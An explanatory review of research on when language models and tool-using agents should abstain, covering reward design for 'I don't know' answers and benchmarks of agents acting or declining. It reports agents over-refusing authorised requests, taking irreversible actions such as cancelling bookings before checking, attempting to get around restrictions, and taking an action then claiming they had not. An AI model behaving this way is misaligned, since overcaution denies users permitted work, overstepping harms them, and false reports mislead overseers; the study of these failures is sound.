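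σ(v) = 1/(1 + exp(−v)),

and otherwise abstains. Training adjusts the number v. If the answer has probability q of being correct, answering earns m = q − (1 − q)L on average. The reward therefore pushes v up or down with a strength of σ′(v) × m, where σ′(v) = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) is the slope of σ.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is β times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the two models' probabilities differ. It pulls v back towards its original value v₀, and the total push on v becomes

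σ′(v) × [m − β(v − v₀)].

The factor σ′(v) multiplies both the reward's push and the pull back. Suppose v starts at 2, where the model answers 88% of the time. By v = −7, it answers 0.09% of the time, and σ′(v) has fallen from 0.105 to 0.0009. The pull back is then about 60 times weaker than at v = 0, even though the model is much further from its starting point.

For a question that the model usually gets wrong, a low v is correct. But v for one question also depends on training with other questions. Suppose L = 4.5 and 80% of the questions are hard. The model has a 25% chance of being right on a hard question and a 95% chance on an easy one. Answering a hard question loses 3.1 points on average, while answering an easy one gains 0.7.

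| Policy | Average reward per question |
|---|---|
| Answer everything | −2.36 |
| Abstain on everything | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | +0.15 |

If the questions share a single v, the hard ones lower it much more strongly than the easy ones raise it. The average reward rises from −2.36 towards 0, so the model appears to improve steadily while it stops answering questions it could get right. Che and colleagues prove that the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time.

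The collapse requires three conditions, and removing any one of them prevents it in the class of models they analyse.

- **Answering everything loses points on average.** The model's average accuracy on the training questions must be below L/(1 + L).
- **The questions share a bounded readout.** The model computes v for every question from the same confidence signal, which stays within fixed limits, plus a shared constant. If each question had its own v, the easy ones could rise while the hard ones fell.
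- **Abstention is a separate action.** The model must choose between answering and abstaining during training, instead of always answering and reporting its confidence.

The collapse need not be permanent. The model can slowly give more weight to the confidence signal until it answers the easy questions again, but this may take longer than any realistic training run. Reversing the KL divergence, so that it averages over the original model's replies instead of the new model's, would keep the answer rate above a floor proportional to β.

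The proof assumes that answers and refusals depend on separate parameters, and that a shared constant can shift the answer rate for all questions. A standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, need not satisfy either assumption, so the proof does not cover ordinary language models. It also leaves out several features of practical training, such as limits on the size of each update. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether real models collapse.

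### How normalisation erases the penalty

GRPO can also change the threshold that the rewards were meant to set. Suppose a model writes eight replies to a question. Seven are "I don't know" and earn 0, and one gives an answer. The table shows what happens to the reward for that answer.

| Reward for the answer | Group average | Standard deviation | Normalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (correct) | 0.13 | 0.33 | +2.65 |
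| −1 (wrong, L = 1) | −0.13 | 0.33 | −2.65 |
| −4.5 (wrong, L = 4.5) | −0.56 | 1.49 | −2.65 |
| −9 (wrong, L = 9) | −1.13 | 2.98 | −2.65 |

A larger penalty also makes the standard deviation larger, and the two effects cancel. If only one of the G replies in a group is an answer, its normalised reward is √(G − 1) when it is right and −√(G − 1) when it is wrong. The average push towards answering is then proportional to q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, which is positive whenever q exceeds 1/2.

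With L = 4.5, a model should abstain if it has a 70% chance of being right, because answering loses 0.65 points on average. But in these groups the normalised reward for answering averages +1.06, so training makes the model answer more often.

This happens only when answers are rare, at rates well below 1/G. When several replies in a group are answers, the designed penalty still counts, and training pushes the answer rate on that question back down until it settles at a value that depends on the group size. If all eight replies are abstentions, every reward is the same and the model learns nothing from the group. At an answer rate of 0.1%, 99.2% of groups contain only abstentions.

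The cancellation may help explain a result in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, which retrained Qwen2.5 7B with different rewards for abstaining. The model answered nearly everything when abstaining earned −1, the same as an error. Coverage dropped abruptly at −0.9, but raising the reward further, up to 0, made little difference. Jha and colleagues found much larger changes with smaller models. The reward therefore affects coverage in some settings but is not a dependable way to control it.

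### Collapse in real models

Che and colleagues tested their predictions on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. To meet the first condition, they built a training set in which the model had a 15% to 35% chance of being right on four-fifths of the questions and at least a 90% chance on the rest. The model's first token had to be one of two, meaning "answer" or "refuse", so they could read the probability of answering directly. They also used a training method that does not divide by the standard deviation, which rules out the cancellation above as the cause.

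The researchers followed 500 separate questions that the smaller model could answer reliably. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from almost 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.002%. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. At the end of training, the reward contributed nothing to the model's updates, and the pull towards the original model contributed almost nothing.

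A control run suggests that the hard questions are the cause. With the reward signal removed from those questions and everything else unchanged, the median probability of answering stayed at 100%.

The larger model, in a single run, also collapsed within ten steps and stayed collapsed for about 6,000. By the end, the median probability had recovered to 100%, but the average was only 65%, so the model still refused many questions it could answer.

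*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) independently reports an early collapse in Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the same rewards that Wei and colleagues used. Abstention rose quickly while correct answers fell. With 64 questions per training step, the model reached 100% abstention and stopped learning. Gao and colleagues attribute this to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which are common early in training and always favour abstaining.

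Wei and colleagues' models did not collapse, and Che and colleagues give two reasons. With L = 1 the intended threshold is already 50%, so the cancellation changes nothing. Retrieved documents may also have made the questions easy enough that answering earned more reward on average than abstaining. The second reason fits Llama on CRAG, which got more right than wrong even before training. It fits less well with Qwen2.5 7B without documents, which got 31% right and 48% wrong before training. After training it got 25% right and 9% wrong, which is clearly better than abstaining on every question. This is consistent with the theory, because the three conditions are necessary for collapse but may not be sufficient.

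### Rewards that adapt to the question

Gao and colleagues' fix, KARL, sets the reward for abstaining separately for each question. If at least one reply in a group is correct, abstaining earns −1, the same as an error. If none is correct, abstaining earns +1. In a first stage, only correct answers are rewarded on half the training questions, so that the model improves its answers before it learns to abstain. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

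| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 / 55 / 6 | 23 / 45 / 33 |
| Fixed rewards of 1, −1 and 0 | 35 / 12 / 54 | 12 / 5 / 83 |
| KARL | 43 / 17 / 41 | 26 / 24 / 50 |

KARL avoided the early collapse at all three batch sizes that Gao and colleagues tried. It produced more correct answers than fixed rewards did, but also more wrong ones. If each wrong answer cancels out one correct answer, KARL scores 26 points on Llama compared with 23 for fixed rewards, but only 2 on Qwen compared with 7.

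One reason may be that KARL's test for an answerable question is easy to pass. If a model has a 10% chance of being right and gives eight answers, at least one is correct 57% of the time. In those cases KARL penalises abstention, even though the model would usually be wrong. The first stage also needs some rewards for abstaining. When Gao and colleagues removed them, the model stopped abstaining and never started again.

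*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses a similar idea for models that search for information. It gives a higher reward for abstaining on questions that the model rarely got right before this training, and lowers the reward if the model starts to refuse too often.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, keep the fixed rewards but add 1 − 2p to the normalised reward for abstaining, where p is the share of attempted answers in a group that are correct. When one attempt in four is correct, abstaining gains 0.5, and when all are correct, it loses 1. Making a similar change before normalisation would shift the group average and weaken the signal from rare correct answers. In their test, that version reduced accuracy by 0.76 percentage points.

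The evidence for TIAR is limited. TIAR beat fixed rewards on 17 of 31 datasets, in a single training run of 20 steps. At 0.3 times the usual strength, both accuracy and the quality of abstention collapsed. TIAR also makes no adjustment when every reply in a group is an abstention, so it cannot get a model that has already stopped answering to start again.

### Training a confidence report

Another fix removes abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and a program outside the model withholds answers whose confidence is below a threshold. Training then has to reward the model for reporting its confidence accurately.

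A *scoring rule* gives a score to a stated probability once the outcome is known. It is *proper* if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. The *Brier score* is strictly proper. For a reported confidence c it is (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and lower scores are better. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected score is

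p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest at c = p. With p = 0.7, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21 and reporting 100% gives 0.30. The plain distance between c and Y would not work, because reporting 70% would give 0.42 and reporting 100% only 0.30.

The Brier score alone would be a bad reward because a model could get a perfect score by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score. When the reported confidence equals the probability p that the answer is correct, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so the model also benefits from choosing the answer most likely to be right.

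Some proper scoring rules can't replace the Brier score here. The *logarithmic score*, for example, adds ln c to the reward for a correct answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would then score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would score 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. Training with their reward gave a calibration error of 0.03 and an accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 0.37 and 63.0% when training for correctness alone. On six other datasets, the calibration error with their reward was still 0.21, down from 0.40 before training.

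Che and colleagues recommend a similar reward, but with more than 1 point for a correct answer. With 1 point, the expected reward p² is almost flat near p = 0, so a model that is nearly always wrong gains little reward from improving. Using 2 points, they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same mix of questions that had caused the collapse. Coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. A single run with the larger model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy.

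In those runs, a simple program estimated the model's confidence from its internal activity. Damani and colleagues' model writes its confidence as a number, but their main experiments measure calibration, not how well a threshold on that number works for abstention. Che and colleagues also did not test refusals in the model's own words. Gao and colleagues saw a collapse in a model that abstains within ordinary replies, but its cause may differ from the one Che and colleagues describe.

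*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* tested a simpler version on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It trained each model only to answer correctly, then fitted a separate program to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer was right. At the same coverage, this method's error rate averaged 26.0%, compared with 27.4% for Wei and colleagues' method. The whole advantage came from Qwen3 8B, where the error rate was 5 percentage points lower. On the other two models, it averaged 0.3 points higher.

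The comparison also included UCPO, another method that adapts its rewards for abstaining. At UCPO's coverage, the separate program had an average error rate of 22.6%, compared with 32.0% for UCPO.

Much of the benefit of abstention training seems to come from better answers. The original model would have been wrong on 84% of the questions where Wei and colleagues' trained models abstained. A cut-off on the original model's confidence, measured by how much the meaning of its repeated answers varied, did equally well. A designer can also move the cut-off after training, while a model trained to abstain may need retraining to change how often it answers.

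## Tool-using agents that should not act

A language model becomes a tool-using agent when software lets it run commands, edit files or call other programs. Abstaining then includes withholding an action, such as a payment, as well as declining in words. Deciding whether to abstain also becomes harder, because the reason to stop may appear only partway through the task, when the agent may already have done something it cannot undo.

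Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that cancelled the flight first, found no suitable replacement and then told the user, who had lost the original booking. Whether the agent should go ahead depended on which seats were free, which it could not tell from the request alone.

Suppose the old booking is worth 100 to the user, the new one 120 and no flight 0, and the new seat has a 70% chance of being available. An agent that checks first and cancels only if the seat is free averages 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 100 = 114. An agent that cancels first averages 0.7 × 120 = 84, which is worse than leaving the booking alone. Doing nothing is worth 100 before the cancellation but 0 after it, so an agent that cancels first has no good null option left if it then finds that the new seat is unavailable.

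### Bugs that someone had already fixed

Users often report bugs that developers have already fixed. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) introduces FixedBench, a benchmark of 200 such cases. Each case gives an agent a real bug report from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of Python programming tasks, after the correct fix has been applied. The agent should then leave the program alone, though it can change comments, documentation and tests without penalty.

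The benchmark appeared in May 2026 with results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B. These agents made needless edits in 35% to 65% of cases, even though the project's history showed the fix as the most recent change. Gloaguen and colleagues call this *action bias*, the term psychologists use for goalkeepers' tendency to dive when they would do better to stand still.

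They tried four prompts on two of the models. The table shows how often each agent correctly left the code alone, with a margin of error of up to about 7 percentage points.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

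The third prompt doesn't say what to do if the bug fails to appear. It made no difference to Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. The fourth adds one sentence: "If the issue is not present (anymore), report that and don't make changes." With this addition, GPT-5.4 mini's rate of correct abstention rose to 88.5%.

An agent might edit the code because it has not noticed the fix, or because it thinks it should change something anyway. To find out which, Gloaguen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label what Sonnet 4.6 did in each run. When given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 made needless edits in 70 runs. In only about 18 of those runs did it acknowledge that the bug was already fixed, so most of these errors look like misjudgments about whether the bug was still there.

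With the third prompt, however, Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged the fix in 159 of 200 runs but left the code alone in only 131, so it edited the code in at least 28 runs despite knowing about the fix. With the fourth prompt, it acknowledged the fix in 162 runs and left the code alone in 161. Reproducing the bug improved the agent's estimate, and telling it that abstaining was an acceptable result made it act on that estimate. These counts are approximate because GPT-5.4 labeled the runs, and its labels only partly matched those of human reviewers on a sample of 50.

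Better evidence also helped. When the project already contained a test for the bug that the agent could run and see pass, correct abstention with the plain bug report rose to 72.7% for Sonnet 4.6 and 70.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. It fell to 50.0% and 52.5%, respectively, when the researchers removed the project's history and left the agent to install the necessary software itself. Raising GPT-5.4 mini's thinking effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased correct abstention only from 61.5% to 65.8%, which is within the margin of error.

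### The cost on partly fixed bugs

A prompt that encourages abstention could also make agents leave real bugs unfixed. The fourth prompt did not reduce the share of untouched bugs that either model fixed. Gloaguen and colleagues then tested 150 bugs to which they had applied an incorrect or incomplete fix written by the weaker model GPT-5 nano, so the agent should still change the code.

| | Sonnet 4.6, report only | Sonnet 4.6, fourth prompt | GPT-5.4 mini, report only | GPT-5.4 mini, fourth prompt |
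|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly left the code alone | 70.7% | 81.3% | 77.3% | 93.6% |
| Fixed the bug | 8.7% | 6.0% | 5.3% | 2.9% |

For GPT-5.4 mini, the fourth prompt prevents 28 needless edits per 100 fully fixed bugs and adds about 16 wrongful abstentions per 100 partly fixed ones. If the two errors are equally bad, the prompt is worth using as long as partly fixed bugs are no more than about 1.7 times as common as fully fixed ones. The number of bugs repaired falls by only two or three per 100, since most of the edits the prompt prevents would have failed anyway. But a false report that a bug is gone may lead the maintainers to close the issue.

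The results with the plain bug report are also hard to explain as a simple preference for acting. Sonnet 4.6 edited the code in 35% of the fully fixed cases and 29% of the partly fixed ones. GPT-5.4 mini did so in about 40% and 23%. These rates are not strictly comparable, because the two sets contain different bugs and the partly fixed ones are harder. Still, an agent that edits working code more often than broken code has trouble telling them apart, and making it more or less willing to act in general will not correct that.

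### Testing both decisions in pairs

*AgentAbstain*, from July 2026, measures both how often agents act when they shouldn't and how often they fail to act when they should. It contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments, such as travel booking and file management. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail that makes it right to act in one and wrong in the other. For example, an agent might have to write a briefing from the approved 2024 draft of a policy. In one version, the records agree that the draft is the approved one. In the other, the file is marked 2024 but the official register lists 2025, and the agent should raise the conflict instead of writing the briefing.

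An agent passes a pair only if it makes the right decision in both tasks. An agent that always acts fails the second task in every pair, and one that always refuses fails the first, so both score zero. An agent that ignores the details and acts with probability p passes a pair with probability p(1 − p), which is never more than 25%.

Liu and colleagues tested 17 models once on each task. The models included several GPT versions from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, three Claude models, two Gemini models, and models from DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and other developers.

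| Model | Right when it should act | Right when it should abstain | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better when it should have abstained than when it should have acted. Its combined score for the two decisions was nearly the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but it wrongly abstained more often and wrongly acted less often.

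Skill at acting is a poor predictor of skill at abstaining. If success in the two halves of a pair were unrelated, the averages in the table would imply a joint score of about 0.806 × 0.591, or 48%, close to the actual 46%. Newer models did not always abstain better. Accuracy on the abstention tasks rose by 13 percentage points between generations of Claude and by 22 between generations of Gemini, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting and worse at abstaining.

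In 97 of the pairs, the reason to abstain appears only after the agent has started using its tools. In 74% of the failures to abstain in these pairs, the agent carried on after a tool had returned the decisive information. But late discovery did not explain why tasks were hard. Agents passed 67% of pairs in which they lacked a necessary tool and only 33% of those with contradictory instructions, although both problems are visible from the start. Their lowest pass rate was 28%, on pairs with conflicting evidence.

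Agents were no more careful when their actions could do lasting damage. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of tasks that would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information.

### Four ways for an abstention task to end

Liu and colleagues used a program to search the record of tool calls for the action the agent should have withheld, and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the final reply declined the task or asked for clarification. The percentages cover every run in which the agent should have abstained.

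| | Declined in words | Did not decline in words |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld the action | 59.9% | 17.8% |
| Took the action | 2.6% | 19.7% |

Only the first outcome, 59.9%, counts as a success. In another 17.8% of runs, the agent did nothing harmful but gave the user no useful explanation. Counting those runs as restraint would raise the total to about 78%, close to the 81% accuracy on tasks where agents should act. That would be too generous, because some of these agents may have got stuck instead of deciding to stop. Also, when a task asks only for information, a wrong report can do harm even if the agent changes nothing.

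The rarest outcome (2.6%) is the worst for the user. The agent takes the action and then claims it didn't, so the user has no reason to look for damage. On tasks that would change something, this happened in about 10% of GPT-5.1's runs and 9% of GPT-5.2's. A benchmark that scored only the final replies would have counted these runs as correct abstentions.

### Checks that block a tool call

A designer can also leave the decision to stop partly to software outside the model. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) places three checks around each sensitive tool call, such as the one a payroll agent would make if a manager wrote "Give Sarah a $500 bonus."

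1. Before the payment, a program checks that all the required details are present. The company has two employees called Sarah and the manager gave no reason for the bonus, so it blocks the call and names what is missing.
2. Once those details are complete, a separate model reads the conversation and checks whether the manager has explicitly approved this payment. If not, the program blocks the call again.
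3. After the payment, the program looks for the new entry in the accounts, up to five times, and issues a warning if it does not appear.

When an action is blocked, the agent can continue the task by asking for the missing detail, making one limited check or handing the decision to a person.

The researchers tested seven models on 120 hazardous requests, which an agent should not simply carry out, and 24 requests that the user had authorised. They compared the checks with an agent that had no abstention policy and one that had only written guidance in its prompt. Each cell in the table gives the share of hazardous requests on which the agent stopped or raised a warning, followed by the share of authorised requests it completed.

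| Model | No policy | Guidance in the prompt | Checks in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

With guidance alone, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 authorised requests. Claude Opus 4.6 declined or questioned most of them even without a policy. Over-abstention can therefore be as serious as acting when the agent should not, and a written instruction can make over-abstention much worse.

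The comparison overstates the effect of the checks, which appear to solve both problems. The prompt for agents with no policy included the instruction "Do not delay", which probably made them more reckless. The prompt used with the checks, unlike the guidance-only prompt, included a sentence telling agents not to ask for confirmation again if the user had already given it. Because the checks can only block calls, they cannot make an overcautious agent act more often. GPT-4o's rise from 4% to 92% must therefore come mostly from the extra sentence, or from differences in how the researchers scored the replies.

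The evidence that checks prevent harm is stronger, since all seven models stopped or warned on 88% to 91% of hazardous requests. But these figures include warnings from the third check, which come after the action. A late warning is useful when a server has failed to restart, but it may not be useful when a payment has gone to the wrong person.

The checks also cause some authorised requests to fail. Llama 3.1 8B completed 22 of 24 authorised requests (92%) without them and 18 (75%) with them. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian suggest adjusting how explicit an approval must be according to the harm a delay would cause and the harm an unauthorised action would cause. Someone must also write the requirements for every tool, which is manageable for a payroll agent with a few tools but hard for an agent with hundreds.

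### Investigating before declining

An agent can also stop before it knows whether stopping is right. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) therefore require what they call *investigated non-action*, in which the agent declines only after collecting the information that shows why it should not act. Their benchmark, SafeActBench, appeared in October 2026 and has 656 cases, 175 of which test this directly.

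Suppose a customer asks for a refund of a duplicate charge. The agent should look up that charge, not another for the same amount, and check that it is a duplicate and qualifies for a refund. If it does not qualify, the agent should refuse. An agent that refuses without looking reaches the same result, but it would also have refused a customer who was owed the money.

The tests used five models: GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Flash versions of Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek-V4. Each model ran in two *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools. In cases where the agent should not have acted, agents stopped before finishing the investigation 22% to 63% of the time, depending on the model and harness. Claude Opus 5 in its usual harness, Claude Code, succeeded in 63.4% of these cases and stopped too soon in 34.9%. All other failures, including taking the action, made up less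 than 2% of cases.

When one action was right, agents often made the opposite error. In 37% to 67% of the runs in which they attempted that action, they did so before they had all the evidence. Once they had it, they nearly always acted correctly. Many of the premature actions may have been harmless because the missing facts would have supported them, but the agents had not established that.

Agents did much better when they only had to judge a proposed action. Three of the ten combinations of model and harness judged at least 95% of a set of cases correctly, but succeeded on at most 52% of the same cases when they had to gather the evidence and act.

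Changing an agent's harness can reduce premature actions but make the agent more likely to do nothing when it should act. With GLM-5.2, a change of harness reduced premature actions from 66% of single-action cases to 29%, but cases in which the model wrongly took no action rose from 1% to 37%. Its overall failure rate hardly changed.

In a further experiment, Lin and colleagues made a decisive record unavailable in 43 cases and tested three of the models. Agents acted less often than before, but still did so in about half the cases. A warning that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect. When the requester claimed that someone had already checked the record and found it satisfactory, agents acted in only 6 to 10 of the 43 cases, perhaps because the claim drew their attention to the missing record.

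Software checks could catch some of these errors, but only if their requirements are specific enough. A check for required fields would approve a refund with a valid charge number and amount, even if the agent had never confirmed that the charge was a duplicate. The requirements in SafeActBench specify which facts the agent must establish about which charge. Lin and colleagues use them only for scoring, so it remains to be tested whether enforcing them in software would make agents investigate or just block more calls.

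### Results on later models

FixedBench and *AgentAbstain* tested models from the first half of 2026 or earlier. Later benchmarks include newer models and find both kinds of error, although none repeats the earlier tests exactly.

The test closest to FixedBench is *DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, September 2026), which covers software documentation. In each item, an agent received a change to a program or a reported gap in the program's documentation, and had to decide whether the documentation needed an update. In the main test set, it needed one in 82 items and did not in 35.

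| Model | Needless updates, of 35 | Missed updates, of 82 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18 | 4 |
| GLM 5.2 | 6 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 17 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each made 22 errors, for an accuracy of 81%. Sol missed fewer updates and Opus 4.8 made fewer needless ones, so the better choice depends on which error does more harm. Sol made fewer needless updates than GPT-5.5, but still made them in about half the cases where it should have done nothing. Each agent ran only once per item, and 35 items are too few to measure small differences.

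Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, studied another kind of false alarm, in which a user wrongly complains about working code. Four Gemini models, up to Gemini 4.0 Argon, made needless edits after 56% to 80% of such complaints (58% for Argon). Bui then had the agents write down, before they read the complaint, their main claims about the code, the checks they had made and their confidence. The agents could consult this record when responding, and needless edits fell to between 23% and 50%.

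The record helped more when agents wrote it before reading criticism. In a separate test on reports and calculations, 58% of the agents' work met the requirements after a round of criticism that mixed valid and mistaken points. This rose to 89% when agents had written the record before reading the criticism, and to 65% when they wrote it afterwards.

Telling an agent to stand firm can also stop it from acting when it should, as with partly fixed bugs. When Gemini 3.5 Flash received valid bug reports on unfinished code, such rules led it to leave the code unchanged after 54% to 70% of the reports. With the earlier record, it attempted a fix for all 11 reports it received, which is encouraging but a very small sample.

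### When an agent needs outside help

Sometimes a task is worth doing but the agent cannot finish it alone. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop: The Evidence-Action Gap in Coding Agents*, took solvable programming tasks and added obstacles, such as files the agent had no permission to change. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with a limit of 80 steps per task.

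When an obstacle called for outside help, agents gathered enough evidence to know this in 98.6% of runs, after an average of about 7.5 steps. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs continued to the limit. Agents were allowed to end the task and mark the result as unverified, but many did not.

The researchers then added a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions for using it. The share of runs that reached the limit fell to 6.7%, and the share with unsafe requests, such as attempts to get around the restrictions, fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. The benefit varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra never reached the limit even without the tool, while the share for Kimi K2.5 fell by 73 percentage points. Qwen3-Coder-30B usually did not use the tool.

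The tool caused a little over-abstention. In ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, agents handed over a task when a temporary fault would have cleared after another try. The tool also did not significantly improve results when the reported bug was already gone. The agent then needs to report that nothing is wrong rather than ask for help.

### Does completion-only scoring cause the bias?

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that agents act too readily because developers train and judge them on completed tasks. Their argument resembles the one about exams that reward guessing. If grading depends only on the final state of a database, an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores as well as one that checked it, while an agent that stops to ask may score nothing. They also cite a finding that graders for web agents give a zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that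 leaks the user's credit card details.

Some benchmarks give agents an incentive to proceed, but not all do. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also cite a study in which an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38% on a well-known benchmark of customer service tasks, more than GPT-4o did.

The link from scoring to behaviour is an inference. Gloaguen and colleagues write that the bias "likely stems" from training dominated by tasks that require a change, and Chen and colleagues also attribute their agents' persistence to training for completion. None of these studies tested whether training an agent with different rewards changes its behaviour. They used finished models, whose training data and rewards are mostly secret.

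The prompt experiments are consistent with the explanation, because agents abstained much more often when the prompt named abstention as an acceptable result. But the experiments show only that agents respond to a stated definition of success. An agent might also edit working code because a bug report implies that the user wants a change, regardless of its training rewards.

The differences between models suggest that completion-only training is at most part of the cause. Claude Opus 4.7 abstained more accurately than it acted, Claude Opus 4.8 missed many needed updates, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused authorised requests. All three models' training presumably included completing tasks, so other parts of their training must be able to offset any bias this creates.

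Question-answering models abstained more or less often when researchers changed the reward for "I don't know", which is direct evidence that rewards affect abstention. A similar experiment for coding agents would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, but also give one copy bugs that had already been fixed and reward it for leaving the code alone. The test would need to include unfixed and partly fixed bugs, because a copy that had only learned to edit less would also do well on the fixed ones.
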